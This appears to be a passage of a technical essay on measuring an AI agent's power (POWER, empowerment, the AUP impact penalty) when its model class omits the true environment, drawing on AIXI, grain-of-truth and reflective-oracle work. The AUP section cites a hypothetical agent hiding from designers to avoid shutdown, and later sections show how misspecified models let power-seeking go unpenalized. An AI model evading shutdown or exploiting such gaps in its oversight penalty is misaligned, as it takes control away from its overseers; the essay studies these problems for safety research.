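# Measuring an agent's power when its model class cannot contain the true environment

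## Measures of power and the place of the agent's model in them

In the theory of artificial agents, a measure of power is a number for how well an agent in a given state could achieve many different goals, or how many different outcomes it could bring about. The number depends on the agent's options rather than its behaviour, so an agent that does nothing can have a lot of power. Theorists use these measures to reason about what capable agents would tend to do, and some roboticists use them as an objective for machines that have no particular task. AI safety researchers have proposed subtracting them from an agent's reward, so that the agent does its job without gaining much control over everything else.

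Calculating any of these measures requires knowing what the agent's actions would lead to. A researcher with a small simulated world can look that up, but an agent estimating its own power has only its model of what its actions lead to. Its model class (or hypothesis space) is the set of environments it can consider. This set may not contain the real environment, the process that actually turns the agent's actions into observations and rewards, in which case the model class is misspecified. The agent may then be unable to represent some real ways of influencing the world, which is different from thinking them unlikely. How usable each measure remains depends first on where the model enters its formula.

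### Markov decision processes

Most of the definitions start from a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function $R$ and a transition function $T$, where $T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. What comes next depends only on the current state and action.

A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. Following a policy produces a stream of rewards, and discounting is a way to add up that stream: a reward $t$ steps away counts $\gamma^t$ times its size, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so that near rewards weigh more and an endless sum stays finite. Some authors leave discounting out and simply add, as do Catenacci Volpi and Polani, in *Goal-Directed Empowerment*. The optimal value $V^*_R(s)$ is the largest expected sum that any policy achieves from state $s$. It obeys the equation

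$$V^*_R(s)=R(s)+\gamma\max_a\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,V^*_R(s').$$

The transition function $T$ appears explicitly in this equation, and the $V^*$ on the right-hand side depends on it again at each later step. An error in $T$ anywhere along a good plan can therefore change the optimal value at the start of the plan.

### Attainable utility and POWER

The attainable utility of a reward function $R$ is this optimal value, which measures how well the agent could do if $R$ were its goal. The quantity $Q_R(s,a)$ is the attainable utility when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts optimally for $R$ afterwards.

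Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, start from the philosophical view that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals, and average attainable utility over a distribution $D$ of reward functions. The plain average has two defects. It credits the agent with the reward of the state it is already in, over which it has no control, and it tends to grow without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Their measure, which they write in capitals as POWER, removes both:

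$$\mathrm{POWER}_D(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim D}\bigl(V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\bigr).$$

The measure depends on the model through $V^*_R$ and, less obviously, through $D$, because $D$ assigns rewards only to states in the MDP.

In the following examples, each state's reward is an independent draw from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. An inescapable state has POWER 1/2, the mean of one draw. A state where the agent can stay, or move to a second state and stay there, has POWER 2/3, the expected maximum of two draws. If the agent can visit the second state only every other step, the first state's POWER lies between 1/2 and 2/3. In general, the expected maximum of $n$ draws is $n/(n+1)$, because all $n$ fall below $x$ with probability $x^n$, and the integral of $1-x^n$ from 0 to 1 is $n/(n+1)$.

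Turner and colleagues also prove that POWER never exceeds the expected reward of the best state in the MDP, and that it equals this bound if the agent can reach every state in one step with certainty and stay there. POWER also depends heavily on $D$. For example, a distribution concentrated on the single goal "be in the dead end" gives the dead end maximal POWER.

### Empowerment

Empowerment is older than POWER and does without goals. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005, and Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, motivate it with a corkscrew: most people would rather own one than not, even with no bottle in sight. The idea is to treat the world as a communication channel. The agent's actions are the message it sends, and its later sensor reading is the message it receives. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel in bits:

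$$\mathfrak{E}(s)=\max_{p(a)} I(S';A\mid s),$$

where $A$ is an action or a sequence of actions, $S'$ the later state or observation, and $I$ the mutual information, that is, how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The maximum runs over all ways of choosing actions at random, whatever the agent actually intends to do. As for the transition model, in this measure it is the channel itself: Catenacci Volpi and Polani use the probabilities of ending in each state after $h$ steps, and nothing else about the environment goes into the calculation.

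If every action has one certain result, the capacity depends only on the number $N$ of distinguishable states within reach, and empowerment is $\log_2 N$ bits. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) uses a closed-loop version, in which each action may depend on what has happened so far. The formula still applies, but $N$ counts whole trajectories instead of end states.

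Salge and colleagues (2013) distinguish an agent's actual empowerment, which depends on its body and the world around it, from the approximation the agent gets from its world model and uses to guide its actions. The quality of that model can skew the approximation. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats empowerment as a property of the interface between agent and environment, the capacity available to the system.

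Ignorance of the state can lower an agent's computed empowerment even when its model is correct. Suppose one button turns a lamp on, another turns it off, and a hidden switch swaps them. An agent that knows the switch's position has 1 bit of empowerment over the lamp. An agent that thinks both positions equally likely computes 0 bits, because it expects each button to turn the lamp on half the time and off half the time. Salge and colleagues state that, in general, empowerment computed without knowledge of the state is at most the average computed with partial knowledge, which is at most the average computed with full knowledge. The agent can remove this kind of shortfall by looking at the switch, because its model already includes both positions.

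A person can also have many bits of influence over an environment without being able to achieve their goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare empowerment with a measure by Heitzig and Potham that is based on a finite family of goals. For each goal, the measure takes the (possibly discounted) probability that a person would attain it if they pursued it, and raises that probability to a power of at least 1. It then takes the logarithm of the sum over all the goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe environments where the interface with the highest empowerment gives the person control over any number of irrelevant details but leaves every goal in the family unattainable. To compute the goal-based measure on a person's behalf, a robot needs a model of how that person would act as well as a model of the world. The bounds Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove hold for the modelled person, and they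 apply to the actual person only as far as the model is accurate.

### The AUP penalty

Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, turns attainable utility into a restraint. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, start from the fact that designers often get a reward function wrong and correct it later, by which time the agent may have done something irreversible. Their remedy is an auxiliary set of other reward functions $R_1,\dots,R_n$, which can be random, and a no-op action $\varnothing$, with which the agent does nothing. The penalty for an action is the total absolute change in attainable utility compared with the no-op:

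$$\mathrm{PENALTY}(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|Q_{R_i}(s,a)-Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\bigr|.$$

To put the penalty on a common scale, the agent adds up the auxiliary attainable utilities of doing nothing:

$$\mathrm{SCALE}(s)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing).$$

It then maximises the AUP reward, which is the ordinary reward $R(s,a)$ minus $\lambda$ times the ratio of PENALTY to SCALE.

Dividing by SCALE keeps the penalty from depending on the arbitrary size of the auxiliary rewards, and $\lambda$ sets how strict the restraint is. Every $Q$ depends on the transition model, so the model affects the estimate for acting, the estimate for doing nothing and the scale.

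Two of the design choices bear on power. First, the penalty compares an action with doing nothing now, rather than with a history in which the agent never acted. If that history were the baseline, a robot that earned a reward for saving a vase from disposal might collect the reward and then dispose of the vase to return the world to the baseline. Second, the penalty counts increases in attainable utility as well as losses. An agent that hides from designers it expects to shut it down raises its attainable utility for nearly every goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not penalize this.

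An earlier version, in Turner (2018), *Towards a New Impact Measure*, explicitly uses the agent's own model $p(o_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)$, the probability of the next observation given the history and the action. The agent calculates attainable utility by looking $m$ steps ahead, alternately averaging over the next observation with $p$ and taking the best next action. The penalty takes its expectations under the same $p$, both after the action and after inaction. The auxiliary set contains all computable utility functions over histories, but even this wide range of goals doesn't make up for outcomes missing from the model. Some of these functions reward precisely the observations an unmodelled device would produce. If $p$ gives those observations probability zero, however, they add nothing to any attainable utility the agent computes.

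The 2019 experiments did not test this weakness. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that plans with a learned model, but the planning agents in their gridworlds had perfect models. These agents also had auxiliary $Q$-values that a separate learner had acquired by exploring the same small worlds. The good results are therefore evidence of how the penalty performs when the model is right.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) presents a later variant for an assistant that cannot see the state directly and holds a probability distribution $b$ over the possible states. The "belief-AUP" penalty is the average, over $k$ auxiliary functions, of the absolute difference between the function's expected value under $b$, which stands for inaction, and under $b'$, the predicted distribution after the action. The assistant can have any degree of uncertainty about which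 possible state is the actual one, but the set-up includes the list of possible states and the simulator that maps each state and action to the next state.

### Modelled power and true power

Each of these measures is a function of a transition model. Modelled power is the measure computed with the agent's model $\hat{T}$, where $\hat{T}$ is the mixture if the agent spreads its belief over several models. True power is the same measure computed with the real transition function $T$.

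What an agent would achieve with its present knowledge is a poor basis for a safety penalty, because the agent could learn more at any time. A person locked in a room with an unlocked hatch under the carpet is, in one sense, stuck, but could still find the hatch. True power counts such undiscovered options because the maximum in $V^*$ runs over all policies, including ones the agent would never think of. It therefore arguably credits the agent with abilities it doesn't have, and it is reasonable to also want a measure based on present knowledge, which would be lower.

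A small example puts numbers on the difference. An agent chooses once between waiting and moving to a desk. If it waits, the only outcomes it can ever reach are A and B. If it moves to the desk, it can still reach both, and a computer terminal there in reality gives it access to seven more, C to I. The agent's model includes the desk but none of these seven outcomes, and no other hypothesis in its model class includes them either, so the terminal is an unrepresentable route to influence. Every action has a deterministic result, and the agent ends in exactly one outcome.

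A goal assigns each outcome a value drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Without discounting, the attainable utility for a goal is the value of the best reachable outcome, which averages 2/3 with two outcomes and 9/10 with nine. In the model, the same two outcomes are reachable whether or not the agent moves to the desk, so the AUP penalty is zero for every goal. In reality, the comparison is between nine outcomes and two, and for seven goals in nine the best outcome lies behind the terminal. The best of the nine is never worse than the best of the two, so the average penalty per goal is 9/10 − 2/3 = 7/30.

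| Quantity | In the agent's model | In the real environment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outcomes within reach after waiting | 2 | 2 |
| Outcomes within reach at the desk | 2 | 9 |
| Average attainable utility after waiting | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Average attainable utility at the desk | 2/3 | 9/10 |
| Average AUP penalty for moving to the desk | 0 | 7/30 (about 0.23) |
| Empowerment at the desk | 1 bit | log₂ 9 (about 3.17 bits) |

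The empowerment figure holds only if the agent's sensors can tell all nine outcomes apart. If outcomes C to I looked the same to the agent, the true figure would be log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits. POWER at the desk is also 2/3 in the model and 9/10 in the true environment, at any discount rate, provided the agent must leave the desk at the next step and collects its outcome's value at every step from then on.

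With a large auxiliary set, dividing by SCALE turns the true penalty into 7/30 ÷ 2/3 = 7/20. Suppose $\lambda$ is 1 and going to the desk earns a reward of 0.2, while waiting earns nothing. The true penalty is larger than the reward, so the agent would stay where it is, but under the modelled penalty it would go to the desk.

Uncertainty within the agent's model does not help here. If the agent suspects that B might become unreachable from the desk, its estimate of average attainable utility falls to between 1/2 and 2/3, further from the truth. The upper bound on POWER also fails if the agent calculates it from its own model. That model has five states (the start, the place where waiting leaves it, the desk, A and B), so the bound is the expected maximum of five draws, 5/6, which is below the true POWER at the desk, 9/10.

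A penalty on power restrains an agent only if the figure it uses is at least as large as the power the agent would really gain. In the desk example, that figure is 0. The penalty therefore needs an upper bound on true power, because an estimate that may be too low can permit the actions whose power the model misses.

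## Why the true environment can lie outside the model class

The agent in the desk example has no hypothesis in which the terminal works, so evidence cannot correct it as it could if the agent only thought the terminal was unlikely to work.

### Low probability and no representation

Suppose the agent gives a prior probability of 0.01 to the hypothesis that the terminal gives access to the seven extra outcomes. It then notices a network cable, which is 1,000 times as probable if that hypothesis is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the hypothesis now has probability

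$$\frac{0.01\times 1000}{0.01\times 1000+0.99\times 1}=\frac{10}{10.99}\approx 0.91.$$

If a hypothesis has a prior of 0, the numerator in Bayes' rule is 0 however strong the evidence is, so the cable can only shift the agent's belief among its other hypotheses.

| Prior probability of the terminal hypothesis | After evidence of 1,000 to 1 | After a second, independent piece of the same strength |
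| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.9999 |
| 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the agent will find out at the desk whether the terminal works before it has to choose an outcome, the average AUP penalty in its model is 7/30 times the probability of the hypothesis. At a prior of 0.01, the penalty is about 0.002, too little to keep the agent away. After seeing the cable, the agent computes a penalty of 0.21, close to the true 0.23. This exceeds the reward of 0.2 from the earlier example, so the agent would stay where it is.

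A learning problem is realizable if the true environment is in the model class and has non-zero prior probability. (If the class has a continuous parameter, such as the bias of a coin, each single value has probability zero, and it is enough that the values near the true one together have non-zero probability.) In a realizable problem, even a very low prior on the true environment does little harm, at least to prediction. The agent's probability for a sequence of observations is a weighted sum over its hypotheses, so it is at least the prior weight $w$ of any one hypothesis times the probability that hypothesis gives the sequence. As *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains, the agent's total logarithmic loss therefore exceeds that hypothesis's loss by at most $\log_2(1/w)$ bits, however long the sequence. This bound is 6.6 bits for a prior of 0.01 and about 20 bits for a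 prior of one in a million, but there is no bound for a prior of zero.

### A world larger than the agent

A textbook Bayesian agent starts with every way the world might be and rules some of them out. An agent that is part of its environment cannot represent all these possibilities in full detail, because it is smaller than the environment and a fully detailed model would have to include the agent and the model itself. For example, a memory of $n$ bits has $2^n$ possible states, while a world consisting of that memory and one light switch has $2^{n+1}$, so the memory cannot have a separate state for each state of the world. Real agents use coarser models, with tables and chairs in place of atoms, and a way to influence the world may depend on a detail that the model leaves out.

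However, size alone does not rule out a correct description. A program can contain its own source code, and a few equations can describe a very large universe. Demski and Garrabrant note that an agent might know the true physics and the initial conditions but be able to work out the consequences only very roughly. The true environment is then in the model class, but this does little to help the agent estimate its power, because it cannot solve the equations that determine what access the terminal gives. They call this logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about what one's own beliefs imply. The standard theory leaves it out because a standard Bayesian agent knows all the consequences of its beliefs.

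### Missing vocabulary and missing actions

Automated planning systems often describe a state as a list of facts, called fluents, such as "this cell is contaminated with oil". In *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, Klassen, McIlraith and Muise list several ways that a model learned from data can lead to plans with unwanted side effects. The model may lack the fluents to represent a side effect, or its dynamics may wrongly show the effect as impossible. The agent gives the effect probability zero in both cases. Correcting a transition probability is enough to fix the dynamics, but a model that lacks the fluent needs a new variable before it has a probability to correct.

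Klassen and colleagues illustrate a model with sufficient vocabulary using a robot truck that leaks oil on its way to a factory, blocking the paths of a beaver and a raccoon. The model has fluents for contaminated cells and rules for what oil does, so a planner can count the goals that the animals could no longer reach and clean a few cells on the way. Without those fluents, the only change the model could represent would be the truck's new position, and the planner would treat the direct route as harmless. Researchers wrote the oil fluents into this model by hand. Klassen and colleagues argue that algorithms that learn models will need to find vocabularies rich enough to describe side effects as well as goals. They add that a user who chooses between several plans may avoid an effect that the model cannot represent, if the user knows about the effect and has time to check for it.

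Designers usually fix the list of actions in advance too. In the standard framework, an environment is a function that takes the history and the agent's next action from the list and gives probabilities for the next percept (an observation and a reward). This framework can represent a new tool, since the agent picks it up and uses it through actions on the list, but not influence that bypasses the agent's choice of action. For example, a computer warms the room whichever output it selects. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent applying for a job as a security guard, where the interviewer may be able to read its source code. If so, the interviewer's decision depends on what the agent would do once hired, and the agent influences that decision just by having the code it has.

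### The model class of AIXI

An obvious response is to make the class enormous. AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, does this. Its hypotheses are programs that take actions as input and output observations and rewards. A program of $\ell$ bits has prior weight $2^{-\ell}$, and AIXI picks the action with the highest expected total reward under the resulting mixture. Every computable environment has positive weight, so the class would include a terminal that a program can simulate.

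AIXI itself, however, is uncomputable. Its model class consists of environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, with estimates that only rise towards the true value. To choose an action, AIXI has to compare two expected values, and estimates from below never settle which is larger, because either may still rise. An environment containing a second AIXI agent is therefore outside the class, as Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, so the usual convergence theorem for AIXI's predictions does not apply there.

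Demski and Garrabrant caution against saying that AIXI assumes a computable world. The bound on its prediction loss holds relative to every computable predictor, even if none of them is true. However, the known optimality results for its actions do assume realizability, and attainable utility depends on actions. Demski and Garrabrant's main objection is that the theory gets its broad model class by making the agent much bigger than the world it acts in.

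In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) studied "joint AIXI", a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions along with its percepts, using a single universal distribution over the whole sequence. AIXI's choices are harder to compute than anything in the distribution's model class, so the process that generates the sequence lies outside the class, even when the rest of the world is trivial. In their test environment, each percept is a copy of the bit the agent has just output. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's model gives to the correct percepts so far shrinks to zero over time. Ordinary AIXI has the copying environment among its hypotheses, so its probability for the correct percepts never falls below a fixed positive number. True empowerment in this environment is 1 bit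 per step, but an estimate from a model that remains unsure whether the percept will match the action can be lower.

This failure may never occur in practice, because the proof relies on adversarial actions that joint AIXI might never choose. It can also be partly repaired. The universal distribution leaves some probability unassigned because some programs stop producing output. If the agent rescales the probabilities to sum to 1 at every step, the probability its model assigns to the correct next percept tends to 1 in any deterministic environment in the class, whatever the actions. Wyeth and Hutter think this is unlikely to extend to stochastic environments, but the question is open.

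### Other agents and the grain of truth

Other agents cause a problem that more memory would not solve. Demski and Garrabrant compare it to mapping a road while its builders can see the map and will build the road to prove it wrong, so that no map can be right, however detailed.

The counterpart of realizability in game theory is the grain of truth condition, which requires each player to give some prior probability to the strategies the others actually use. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that if players in an endlessly repeated game meet this condition, reason as Bayesians, and see each other's moves, their play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing only their own strategy. The condition is hard to meet because each player's best strategy depends on their beliefs about the others, whose strategies depend in turn on their own beliefs.

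In small cases, a player's model class can contain the opponent's true strategy even when the opponent is also choosing a best reply. One such class for the repeated prisoner's dilemma consists of the strategies "cooperate until round $t$ or until the other player defects, then defect forever", one for each $t$, including $t = \infty$. Whatever a player believes about which of these the opponent is using, one of them is a best reply. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) note in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that if tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, is added to the class, the best reply may fall outside it.

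Meulemans and colleagues explain why adding the missing strategy doesn't help. If player 2's class lacks player 1's strategy and we add it, player 2's beliefs change, and so may player 2's best strategy. Player 1's class may lack this new strategy, and adding it there can in turn change player 1's strategy. A solution has to be a fixed point, a class that already contains the best strategies for beliefs about that same class. The grain-of-truth problem is to find such a class that is large enough to be interesting.

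The missing strategies matter to an agent estimating its power because it can have influence through other agents. If no hypothesis describes how a person would respond to an offer, the agent's model leaves out whatever that person would have done for it.

### How reflective oracles supply a grain of truth

Leike and colleagues built a large class of this kind using reflective oracles, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Paul Christiano had introduced in 2015. In computability theory, an oracle is a hypothetical component that answers questions a program could not answer by itself. A reflective oracle answers queries about whether a program $T$, given an input $x$, outputs 1 with probability greater than a fraction $p$. $T$ may query the same oracle while it runs. The oracle must return 1 if the probability of output 1 is above $p$, and 0 if the probability of output 0 is above $1-p$. In all other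 cases it may return either answer at random.

This freedom to randomise prevents contradictions. A program could query the oracle about whether the program itself is more likely to output 1 than 0, and then do the opposite of the answer. A definite "yes" would make the program output 0, and a definite "no" would make it output 1, so either answer would be false. If the oracle tosses a fair coin, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, which is the case where the rules allow a random answer.

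The construction then goes as follows.

1. Take every program that can use randomness and query the oracle. Some of them may run forever without an output, which leaves probability unassigned. By querying the oracle at different values of $p$ and narrowing in on the point where its answer changes, one obtains probabilities that sum to 1. The completed programs are the class of environments.

2. Form the Bayesian mixture over this class. A program with the oracle can approximate the mixture from below, so after completion the mixture is itself in the class.

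3. Calculate the best achievable value. Up to any fixed horizon this takes finitely many steps of averaging over percepts and choosing the best action, and the rewards beyond the horizon can add no more than the discount weight that remains. The program thus has an upper and a lower estimate that close in on the optimal value.

4. Choose an action. Estimates alone cannot settle a tie between two actions $\alpha$ and $\beta$, so the agent uses the oracle. It writes a program that outputs 1 with probability $\tfrac12\bigl(V^*(\alpha)-V^*(\beta)+1\bigr)$, where each $V^*$ is the best value after that action, and asks whether this exceeds 1/2. With values of 0.9 and 0.6 the probability is 0.65, and the oracle's answer sends the agent to $\alpha$. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, and either action is optimal.

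The Bayes-optimal agent is therefore a program with access to the oracle. When such agents are in a computable world, none of them has to simulate another agent that is simulating it. The world as each agent experiences it is again a program with access to the oracle, so it is in the class and has positive prior probability.

Reflective oracles are not computable, but Leike and colleagues prove that at least one is limit computable, meaning that a program can produce a sequence of approximations that converges to it. The program keeps a table of approximate answers to the first $k$ queries, checks in finite time that the table is consistent so far, extends it to $k+1$ queries, and backtracks when no consistent extension exists. Each entry eventually settles, but the program cannot detect when this has happened.

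### Later extensions

The 2016 paper was mainly about agents that do not know which game they are in. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) report that the 2016 paper had not fully proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supply one. They distinguish two conditions. The weaker one, which is enough for Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, requires that anything an agent's beliefs give probability zero also has probability zero in reality. The stronger one requires the true environment to be a hypothesis with positive weight, as in realizability. Their class of environments contains every environment whose probabilities a program can calculate to any chosen precision.

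Earlier theorems had suggested that no such solution was possible. John Nachbar's theorem assumes that for every randomising strategy in the class, there is a deterministic one that only takes actions the first plays with at least some fixed probability. The reflective class violates this assumption because it contains a strategy that, at step $t$, uses the oracle to find what the $t$-th program would do and does the opposite. No deterministic strategy in the class can agree with it at every step. Dean Foster and Peyton Young's impossibility theorem adds a small random real number to each reward, so two actions almost never have exactly the same value and rational players have no reason to randomise. Wyeth and colleagues answer that their class is countable and excludes arbitrary perturbations of this kind, and that the way the oracle completes non-halting programs can make two values exactly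 equal. This answer is mathematically sound, but it is less convincing as an account of real agents because it relies on ties produced by the oracle.

They also apply the class to Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own future behaviour and improves on it only one step ahead. It estimates an action's value by assuming that it will then act as it predicts, so the estimate is at most the attainable utility in the same model. The estimate is closer to what the agent would achieve with its present abilities than to what it could achieve.

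Meulemans and colleagues go further and let each hypothesis describe a whole universe, including the agent. A single mixture predicts both percepts and the agent's own actions. They show that reflective oracles work here too, and offer an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, whose oracle answers questions about the mixture's own predictions. Unlike a reflective oracle, the inductor does not distribute the probability of non-halting programs arbitrarily. But it limits how often a program may query the oracle, so its agents plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. It is also tied to one prior, whereas a single reflective oracle can serve agents with different priors.

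In this setting the agent's action is also evidence about other agents that resemble it. An agent playing the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself expects that if it cooperates, the copy will too. If it calculates attainable utility from these conditional predictions, it credits its own action with the copy's cooperation, which the action does not cause. Whether this should count as power is a matter of definition. The definitions of POWER and the AUP penalty start from a transition function and do not settle the question.

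### Power estimates with a grain of truth

If an agent with a reflective oracle knew which environment in the class it was in, it could calculate its attainable utility to any precision, for any reward function that it can compute, and hence also an AUP penalty. An agent that has to learn its environment gets a weaker guarantee. Leike and colleagues use a theorem of Hutter's that for any policy $\pi$, as long as the agent follows $\pi$,

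$$V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_t)-V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h_t)\to 0$$

with probability 1, where $\mu$ is the true environment, $\xi$ the agent's mixture and $h_t$ the history up to time $t$. The agent learns what its actual policy is worth. Attainable utility, however, is the value of the best policy, which the agent may never try, and the AUP penalty compares an action with doing nothing, when the agent can only do one of the two.

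The agent's estimate can still be badly wrong when its model class includes the terminal hypothesis. Suppose the agent gives that hypothesis a probability of 0.01 and always waits where it cannot see the desk. It never gets evidence about the terminal, so its modelled penalty for going to the desk stays at a hundredth of the true penalty.

A prior can also discourage the agent from exploring. Leike and colleagues discuss "dogmatic" priors, which assign a very high probability to the agent getting zero reward forever if it departs from a particular policy. Their example is matching pennies, where two players each choose a side of a coin. Player 1 wins if the sides match, and player 2 wins if they differ. With suitable dogmatic priors, player 1 repeats heads, heads, tails forever and player 2 always plays heads, so player 2 wins a third of the rounds. Player 2 could win every round by repeating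 tails, tails, heads. Both players have a grain of truth, but neither risks deviating from its policy to learn more.

More exploration helps in part. Under Thompson sampling, the agent repeatedly samples an environment from its current beliefs and acts optimally for that environment for a while. In the reflective class, the expected gap between the value of this policy and the best achievable value tends to zero. Combined with the convergence above, this means the agent's estimate of its own policy's value also approaches its true attainable utility, on average, for the one reward function it is pursuing. Computing POWER and the AUP penalty requires estimates of attainable utility for many reward functions the agent is not pursuing, and the theorem does not cover those.

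The guarantee also compares values only from the current history onwards, so an agent that destroyed most of its options early on can still satisfy it. Exploration may include the actions that a penalty on power should prevent.

The reflective class deals well with another source of misspecification, missing state features, because a hypothesis is a program and can have any internal variables it needs. It does not correct a wrong list of actions, because Leike and colleagues assume finite sets of actions and percepts that are fixed in advance. If two outcomes give the agent the same percepts, both at the time and later, it has no evidence to tell them apart.

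### Agents with bounded computation

All these agents have unlimited computing power. The limit-computable oracle can be approximated, but the program cannot determine at any point how close its current answer is. A power estimate from it would therefore have no error bar and could not supply the upper bound that a penalty needs. Wyeth and Hutter, who think highly of the reflective version of AIXI, call the lack of any limit on computation its serious weakness. They also say it is unclear how such an agent treats recursive self-improvement, in which an agent makes itself or its successors more capable. For a real agent, extra computing power is a plausible way to gain influence. An agent that already works out every consequence of its beliefs gains nothing from a faster processor, so its power estimate would give this route no value.

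The solution also assumes all agents consult the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for people, though they suggest it may be reasonable for an agent modelling itself, or perhaps for members of a common culture.

A model class can also be misspecified because the agent can't work out every consequence of its beliefs. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no computable set of probabilities can agree with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich mathematical theory. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that a computable prior over mathematical facts contains no fully correct hypothesis. What a bounded agent could achieve depends partly on such facts, such as whether a certain search will succeed, and its class of hypotheses about them is misspecified before it makes any observation.

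## How missing and mistaken parts of a model distort measured power

An agent's power can still be computed when its model class leaves out the true environment, but whether the result is too low or too high depends on how the model is wrong. The table gives the direction of the error for four kinds of defect. The derivations behind the table and the worked examples below are the author's own unless a source is named.

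| Defect in the model | Attainable utility and POWER | Empowerment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Some of the agent's own actions are missing | Never too high | Never too high |
| Different observations count as one | Never too high, if the states and rewards behind them are right | Never too high |
| Different states count as one | Too low or too high | Too low or too high |
| Some transitions are false | Too low or too high | Too low or too high |

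The AUP penalty can err in either direction under all four, because it is a difference between two estimates.

### Missing actions

Suppose the model lacks some of the agent's actions but is otherwise accurate. It has the true probabilities and rewards for the actions it contains, and those actions never lead to a state missing from the model. The desk example fits if the terminal accepts seven commands, one for each outcome from C to I, and the model lacks all seven.

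Any policy $\pi$ that the agent can form in such a model is also a policy in the real environment, one that never uses the other actions. Under $\pi$, the probability of a sequence of states and actions is the product

$$\pi(a_0\mid s_0)\,T(s_1\mid s_0,a_0)\,\pi(a_1\mid s_1)\,T(s_2\mid s_1,a_1)\cdots$$

Every factor is the same in the model and in reality, and so are the rewards along the way, so $\pi$ has the same value in both. Let $\hat\Pi$ be the set of policies in the model and $\Pi$ the set of all real policies. Since $\hat\Pi$ is part of $\Pi$,

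$$\hat V^*_R(s)=\max_{\pi\in\hat\Pi}V^{\pi}_R(s)\;\le\;\max_{\pi\in\Pi}V^{\pi}_R(s)=V^*_R(s).$$

Modelled attainable utility is therefore a lower bound on true attainable utility for every reward function. The same holds for $Q_R(s,a)$ if the model includes the action $a$, because the argument still works when the first action is fixed.

The bound also holds for POWER, because POWER subtracts the same reward and multiplies by the same positive factor in the model and in reality. The averages are comparable as long as the distribution of goals over the model's states is the same in both.

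Empowerment involves no values, so it needs a slightly different argument. Any probability distribution over the modelled actions is also a distribution over all the real actions, with probability zero for those the model omits. The true maximum is therefore taken over a larger set of distributions, so the true channel capacity is at least as large as the modelled one. The two can be equal, because an omitted action may add an input to the channel without adding a new effect, as a second "off" button for a lamp does.

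Omitting outcomes from a model can lower measured empowerment far more than average attainable utility. Suppose a model contains 2 of a million reachable outcomes, and goals value each outcome independently and uniformly, as in the desk example. The average attainable utility is then 2/3 in the model and almost 1 in reality, while empowerment is 1 bit in the model and about 20 bits in reality. The average also hides large errors on particular goals. An agent whose goal was to reach outcome C would have an attainable utility of 0 in the model and 1 in reality.

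The lower bound holds only if the missing actions are the agent's own. Suppose a guard sends the agent to A whenever it heads for B, and the model leaves out the guard, so it wrongly predicts that the agent can reach B. Under the model, the average attainable utility after waiting is 2/3. The agent can actually reach only A, so the true average is 1/2. An agent that overlooks what other people can do to stop it may therefore overestimate its power.

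### Merged observations

A model may also treat as one reading several that the agent's sensors can tell apart. Let $O$ be the real reading and $O'$ the coarser one in the model. Since $O$ determines $O'$, the chain rule for mutual information gives

$$I(A;O)=I(A;O')+I(A;O\mid O')\;\ge\;I(A;O').$$

The inequality holds because mutual information is never negative. It is a case of the data-processing inequality, the rule that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. It holds for every way of choosing actions at random, including the best one, so modelled empowerment is at most true empowerment. Suppose the agent at the desk knows all nine outcomes, but its model records C to I as the single reading "something on the screen". It computes an empowerment of about 1.58 bits, although its sensors support about 3.17. If the model instead includes distinctions the sensors cannot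 make, the agent overestimates its empowerment.

A model can underestimate attainable utility when it omits details that the agent could react to. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and a light is red or green depending on which box holds it. If the model records only that the light is on, the agent's best chance of finding the prize under the model is 1/2. The agent's real chance is 1, because it can see the colour. The estimate is again a lower bound, because every policy that ignores colour is also available in reality and has the same value there.

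This argument assumes that the model still contains both arrangements of the boxes and the right reward for each. If an agent learns its model from its readings, the model may well use those readings as its states, and measured power can then be too high or too low.

### Merged states

Imagine two doors that look identical, with no way to get from one to the other. The agent's key fits one of them and not the other. The agent has practised equally often at both, and its model has only one state for them, "at a door". In that model, each try of the key succeeds with probability 1/2, independently of the tries before it. The probability of getting in within ten tries is

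$$1-\left(\tfrac12\right)^{10}\approx 0.999.$$

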